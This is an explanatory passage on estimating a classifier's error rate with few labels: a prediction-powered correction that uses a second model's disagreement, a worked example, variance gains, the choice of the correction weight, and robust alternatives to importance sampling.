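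Estimates that rely on a model's predictions can also keep their advantage if labels correct the predictions instead of being replaced by them. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, warn that the bias of a purely model-based estimate becomes "increasingly problematic as the labelling budget grows". Their own method has a second model label the entire pool cheaply, then uses those labels only to check how unusual the sample is:

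estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ v_m × (z_m − λ(a_m − A)).

As before, z_m is 1 if the classifier got the m-th labelled image wrong, and v_m is that image's weight. The new term a_m is 1 if the second model disagrees with the classifier on that image, A is the share of the whole pool on which the two models disagree, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the classifier gets 17 of 100 randomly sampled images wrong. The second model disagrees with it on 15 of the 100 but on only 12% of the pool, which suggests that the sample was unusually hard. With λ = 1, subtracting this 3-point difference lowers the estimate from 17% to 14%. The correction averages zero over many samples, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the second model is poor.

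The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the correction and the error in the original estimate. With the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. If the second model is weak and λ is too high, the correction adds noise instead. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues expect λ = 1 to help when the correlation is above a half, and the more cautious λ = 0.5 to help when it is above a quarter. A tester can also estimate λ from the labels, which brings back a small bias that vanishes as labels accumulate.

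If the classifier's scores are a poor guide to its errors, weighted sampling can be worse than random sampling by a constant factor, and labelling more images won't fix this. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro saw a mild case on a small set of breast-cancer measurements, where importance sampling was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adjusts a given sampling rule so that the variance of the estimate is no higher than under the original rule or under uniform sampling, whichever is lower. The best rule depends on how wrong the model is likely to be on each input, which a tester would still have to estimate.
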